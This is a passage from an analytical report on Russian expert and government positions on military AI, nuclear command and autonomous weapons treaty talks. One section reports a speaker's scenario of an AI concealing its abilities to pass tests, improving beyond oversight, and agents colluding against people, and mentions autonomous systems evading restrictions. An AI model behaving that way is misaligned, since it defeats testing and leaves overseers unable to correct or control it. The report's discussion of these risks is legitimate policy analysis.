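Official contacts were slower to recover. The two governments held two rounds of talks on strategic stability in 2021, with separate expert consultations on cybersecurity, but the talks stopped after the invasion. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the US European Command announced that the two countries would restore a high-level military dialogue. Ryan (2026) noted in *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* that the command had not explained what this meant. He expected the dialogue to be less helpful than people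 hoped, but better than silence.

### Pledges on human control

The nuclear powers have meanwhile made promises of their own about AI and nuclear weapons, mostly separately. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026, records these statements:

| Country | Occasion | What it says about human control |
|---|---|---|
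| United States | National report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, May 2026 | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | Humans control all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
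| Russia | National report for the NPT conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Response to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports human control and urges every nuclear power to endorse it |

These promises are less strict than Stepanova's advice. Suppose software wrongly classifies a group of satellites as incoming warheads, an officer passes on the assessment, and a president with six minutes to decide orders a launch. A human made the decision, so the launch would not break a pledge like China's. The American, British and French wording also requires human involvement in the actions that inform the decision, but an officer forwarding the software's conclusion might be enough to meet that requirement. Stepanova's advice, read broadly,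 would have kept the software out of the process.

There is a reasonable case against such a broad exclusion. ORF, an Indian think tank, argues that AI could process warning data more accurately and reduce false alarms. It cites a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found that the United States, China and Russia all emphasise AI's role in supporting command decisions. If all three see a benefit, they are unlikely to accept a ban. A narrower rule might require an older, separate system to confirm any AI alarm before it reaches the leadership. This would preserve some of the benefit but leave leaders less time to respond.

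Russia's pledge is less precise than the American one. In December 2024 Moscow told the United Nations that it regards human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint. In the same document it opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is partly fair, since the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions. But the phrase "a decisive role" is no clearer, and it could allow Perimeter. Moscow could argue that leaders who activate the system in a crisis have already exercised their judgment, even if no human approves the eventual launch.

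Moscow also does not seem inclined to let others check. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on Russia's papers for the NPT conference, quotes a warning that an "ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks. Buzhinsky's 2021 paper was more favourable to openness.

### The talks before Shenzhen

In November 2026 the three largest nuclear powers reportedly tried to turn their separate statements into a joint commitment. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, said that Russian, Chinese and American officials were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals before their leaders met in Shenzhen. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), they had narrowed the agenda to subjects on which agreement seemed possible, after North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine had largely dropped off it. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала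 о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) said the aim was an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field. No separate Russian-American talks on military AI are publicly known.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might be easier to reach than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. Three days before the summit, however, the newsletter *STRATDELA Issue 47 (semi-special)* (2026) called the topic overhyped and doubted that any country would open its nuclear command systems to outsiders. Both could be right, because the governments could promise human control without showing each other anything, though none of them could then tell whether the others were keeping the promise.

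The summit produced no announced agreement on the subject. The declaration's clauses on nuclear war and nuclear risks, as quoted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), do not mention AI. According to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he did not include Putin in that remark. The next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or with China as well. Kommersant also quoted him as saying it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

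## The PIR Center's work on military AI and autonomous weapons

Most of the PIR Center's work on military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, on which Buzhinsky has made no known statement. The main author is Vadim Kozyulin, a former diplomat who became a researcher at the institute in 1994 and now sits on the Executive Board that Buzhinsky chairs. Kozyulin thinks that nobody can stop armies from developing autonomous weapons and that such weapons can obey the laws of war, which is close to the Russian government's position. But he has warned that AI will gradually take strategic decisions away from people, and has offered a reason for limiting autonomous weapons that Moscow refuses to discuss.

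### Kozyulin on early warning and the arms race

Kozyulin's main paper on the subject is *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* (2019), or "Artificial intelligence in the military sphere". He writes that no soldier or politician would admit that AI makes strategic decisions, for example in early warning systems. He suspects that AI will end up making them anyway, through a series of small steps. Software already collects and analyses information for officers. As events speed up, officers have less time to assess them, so the software also drafts the options they choose from. At some point the officer becomes a "brake" on the process, and the military hands the decision to the software too. Kozyulin sees a sign of this in an American discussion about building an automatic nuclear system like Russia's Perimeter, but he does not comment on Russia's own system.

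The argument is stronger for conventional combat than for nuclear war. A crew facing a swarm of drones may have seconds to react, and an army that waits for a human decision may lose. But AI doesn't change the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which is about half an hour. If AI cut the analysis of a warning from six minutes to one, leaders would gain five minutes to think. They would lose that time if the opponent's weapons became faster or harder to detect. They might also come to trust the software so much that the extra time made no difference, which is probably the more realistic version of Kozyulin's fear.

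Buzhinsky sorts the dangers of military AI into three groups: the loss of human control over weapons, the effect on strategic stability, and the transfer of intelligence, communications and planning to software. He thinks the public has noticed only the first. He had presented the same three groups at a PIR Center seminar on 31 May 2019, which representatives of the Foreign Ministry and the Red Cross attended, according to PIR Center's *Autonomous Systems At The Battlefield* (2019).

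Kozyulin's writing on strategic stability is closest to Buzhinsky's concerns. He expects autonomous weapons to make the oceans more transparent and, in time, to find and follow missile submarines. In January 2021, Buzhinsky connected AI with the survival of submarines. He may have taken the idea from Kozyulin, but it was common among specialists by then.

In the rest of the 2019 paper, Kozyulin argues that Russia could not afford an arms race but might have to join one anyway, because a country that fell behind might never catch up. He calls this pressure "technological dictate". He writes that Russia's entire defence budget was about $48 billion, while the United States spent almost $90 billion on military research and development alone. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because soldiers and weapons cost much less in Russia, but his conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

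Kozyulin did not think anyone would win such a race. He doubted that any country could regain the position the United States held in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and expected weaker countries to look for the most destructive asymmetric responses. He also thought no existing forum could stop the process, and hoped a political leader would take up the cause. His model was Jawaharlal Nehru, who called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, nine years before a treaty banned them in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

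The 1963 treaty is a less encouraging precedent than he suggests. It left out underground tests, largely because the two superpowers could not agree on how to verify a ban on them, and military software is harder to detect than an underground explosion.

### Whether autonomous weapons can obey the law

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Participants already disagreed about whether a machine can do this at the PIR Center's round table on military robots, which Kozyulin moderated and the center reported on in March 2017.

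Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the round table that states should start discussing a pre-emptive ban and define how much human control each attack requires. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), worried that diplomats were discussing remote control by an operator and leaving full autonomy aside. Andrey Grebenshchikov of the Russian Foreign Ministry replied in effect that existing law already restricted such weapons, if armies strictly observed it. Albert Efimov, who ran a robotics centre at the Skolkovo Foundation, thought the fears were somewhat premature because robots that chose their own targets were hard even to imagine. Such robots are no longer hard to imagine, and in November 2026 The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described weapons with minimal human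 oversight as something that may become common on battlefields.

On 24 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kozyulin argued that autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law as well as people do, and perhaps better, according to PIR Center's *International Humanitarian Law And International Regulation Of The Laws Were Discussed* (2022). As evidence, he said that all the violations recorded in recent decades had involved 20th-century weapons.

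This is weak evidence, because armies had hardly used autonomous weapons. If human crews break the law in one strike out of a thousand, ten lawful strikes by an autonomous weapon show almost nothing. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a former assistant to the institute's founder, reported a better argument after the seminar, which is that soldiers' emotions can lead to bad decisions and machines have no emotions. But a machine without emotions can still mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle and kill the farmer, so the answer depends on which kind of error is more common. It also depends on the place, since software might do well against warships at sea and badly in a crowded town.

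In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, compares the claim with the war in Ukraine. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120% in 2025, to 577 dead and 3,288 injured. Russian operators have deliberately hunted civilians with drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which keep the operator in control even under jamming. Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have so far weakened compliance with the law.

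His evidence counts strongly against the idea that more precise weapons make an army more law-abiding. It is a weaker case against autonomous weapons, because people were steering the drones that hunted civilians. If anything, it shows that human control does not protect civilians when the operator wants to kill them.

Kozyulin returned to the subject at a seminar on 2 April 2026, which the institute held with MGIMO, the university attached to the Foreign Ministry. He called AI "merely a tool" and said that responsibility for killing with it "lies solely with humans", according to PIR Center (2026). He argued that a ban was impossible but that states could and should discuss forms of control.

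In 2019 he had told the earlier seminar that people who hand powers to AI also hand over part of their responsibility. The two statements are compatible if in 2019 he was describing what happens in practice and in 2026 what the law should require. But the practice can prevent the law from holding anyone responsible. Suppose software labels a bus as a troop carrier and an officer has twenty seconds to approve a strike. The officer is responsible on paper but could not have checked the label, and the programmer could not have foreseen the error. A court might acquit both of them. Kozyulin said in April that people were already carrying out commands issued by AI, and he wanted to preserve human control over command and intelligence systems. Such control would require time and information that the officer in this example does not have.

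### Tseshkovskaya on AI that conceals its abilities

Tseshkovskaya, now a member of the institute's Advisory Board and head of marketing at the driverless-truck company Evocargo, is much less confident that AI will remain a tool. At another seminar with MGIMO, which PIR Center (2025) reported on 3 December, she described how a system might surpass human intelligence and hide it. The system would then improve itself faster than people could follow, and they might notice too late to intervene. She said that nobody had worked out how to align AI with human values, and that large technology companies were reluctant to accept strict regulation.

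If she is right, testing offers less protection than governments assume, because a system that hid its abilities would behave well in tests. A student asked whether several AI agents could restrain one another. She replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, thinks this would not work because the agents might cooperate against people.

Another student asked about AI in military command. Tseshkovskaya thought it unlikely that AI would completely replace officers in the coming decades, and said that Russia was still working on basic technology and computing capacity. That forecast seems overconfident given her own scenario, in which AI could improve itself too fast for people to follow. She also expected countries that built AI into their government and defence to gain a large strategic advantage. Kozyulin had called this pressure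 technological dictate.

Speaking about weapons at the April 2026 seminar, she added that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one and that a more autonomous system finds more sophisticated ways around its restrictions. Kozyulin, the main speaker that day, gave a rather different account of the technology.

### Moscow's position

The Russian government's position has changed very little. Its 2024 submission to the UN saw no convincing reason to ban autonomous weapons immediately or to adapt humanitarian law to them, and its 2025 submission extended the argument to all weapons that use AI. Its fullest recent statement is a working paper from June 2026. Russia is willing to discuss military AI at the UN, but it considers restrictions premature until states agree on definitions, including one for AI.

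It also insists that each state decide how to keep humans in control, and that this control need not be direct. The possible methods it lists include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, along with testing, trained operators and the ability to switch a system off. Moscow could therefore regard a weapon as under human control if a commander sent it out for two hours to attack only artillery within a ten-kilometre square, even if nobody approved the individual strikes. These methods are sensible, and the Red Cross has also asked for limits on autonomy, but it wants them to be binding.

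The weakness is that each government would judge its own compliance. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, a process known as an Article 36 review. Russia points out that the article does not prescribe how to conduct the review or require states to publish the result, and it considers this flexibility an advantage. At the May 2019 seminar, Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School proposed 16 elements that reviewers of AI weapons could consider. Russia accepts a voluntary exchange of good practice but not a common procedure.

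It also calls for keeping ethics, human rights law and human dignity out of the talks. It rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective, although its own list of control methods begins with making systems more reliable.

PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a yearbook chapter that appeared online without an author's name, follows this position almost point by point. It says Moscow's main arguments are impossible to disagree with. It also concedes that most states have no procedure for reviewing weapons, but shortly afterward calls a mandatory review system redundant.

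The chapter is more useful on definitions. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Russia would limit the talks to unmanned systems "that are not munitions" and that operate without any involvement by an operator. Russia's definition therefore excludes a loitering munition that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, which the Red Cross definition covers. This exclusion helps opponents of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons do not yet exist, although armies already use weapons that the Red Cross wants to regulate.

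### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and since 2016 they have done so in the Group of Governmental Experts. Russia calls the Group the "optimal platform" and in June 2026 asked for it to be given a new mandate after the end of the year. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any state can block a treaty.

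The Red Cross and the campaigners want binding rules because they do not think governments will restrain themselves. They also argue that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies, even if it never makes a mistake. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 proposed elements for a binding agreement. By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

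Moscow answers that the law places duties on people, so nobody can demand humanity from a machine. The yearbook chapter adds that a new ban needs clear evidence that a weapon can never be used lawfully. That test is reasonable for weapons that armies already know well, but members of the same convention have not always waited for such evidence. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before the weapons were in wide use.

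The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries then weakened the text. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the drafting. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three all of these words were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"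 without settling whether it would be binding.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the convention's 128 members will keep talking until 2028. The Group's work will therefore probably continue in some form, and Russia and the United States will each keep a veto over the result. This is close to what Moscow asked for in June. In its statement of 20 November, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Four days later, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

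Løvold thinks that states which want a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere, as they did with the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which Russia, the United States and China never joined. A similar treaty might discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them. Moscow objects that taking the talks outside the convention would fragment the debate, and the yearbook author fears that it would fragment the UN's disarmament machinery. Russia's objection is weaker because it has not allowed negotiations inside the convention.

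### How far the institute's authors differ from the state

Kozyulin shares Moscow's main conclusions but treats some questions as open that Moscow considers settled. In 2022 he called human dignity the real reason to consider limits on autonomous weapons, while the government regards dignity as an inappropriate topic for the talks. In April 2026 he said that states still had to determine whether existing law was sufficient. He also spoke of stagnation in the international discussion and hoped that the convention could become the best forum for it, whereas Moscow says that the convention's expert group already is. These departures are small, but they may mean more than they would elsewhere, because public disagreement with the state is risky in wartime Russia and Kozyulin has worked at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy.

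The PIR Center's work differs more from Moscow's position on the risks of the technology. Moscow's June paper treats AI as neutral, dwells on its advantages and does not discuss nuclear weapons. Kozyulin expected in 2019 that new military technology would make the world less predictable and could threaten missile submarines. Tseshkovskaya counts the opacity of AI decisions among the main dangers, while Moscow does not want explainability on the agenda. However, she agreed with the government on an important point in 2022, when she preferred regulating autonomous weapons to banning them.

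Buzhinsky has no documented role in this work. PIR Center's accounts of the 2017 round table and the four seminars do not name him as a speaker, commentator or guest, and nothing shows that he commissioned or edited the publications. He probably knows Kozyulin's arguments, since they serve on the same board. But Kozyulin and Tseshkovskaya disagree with each other, so he could not agree with everything the center has published.
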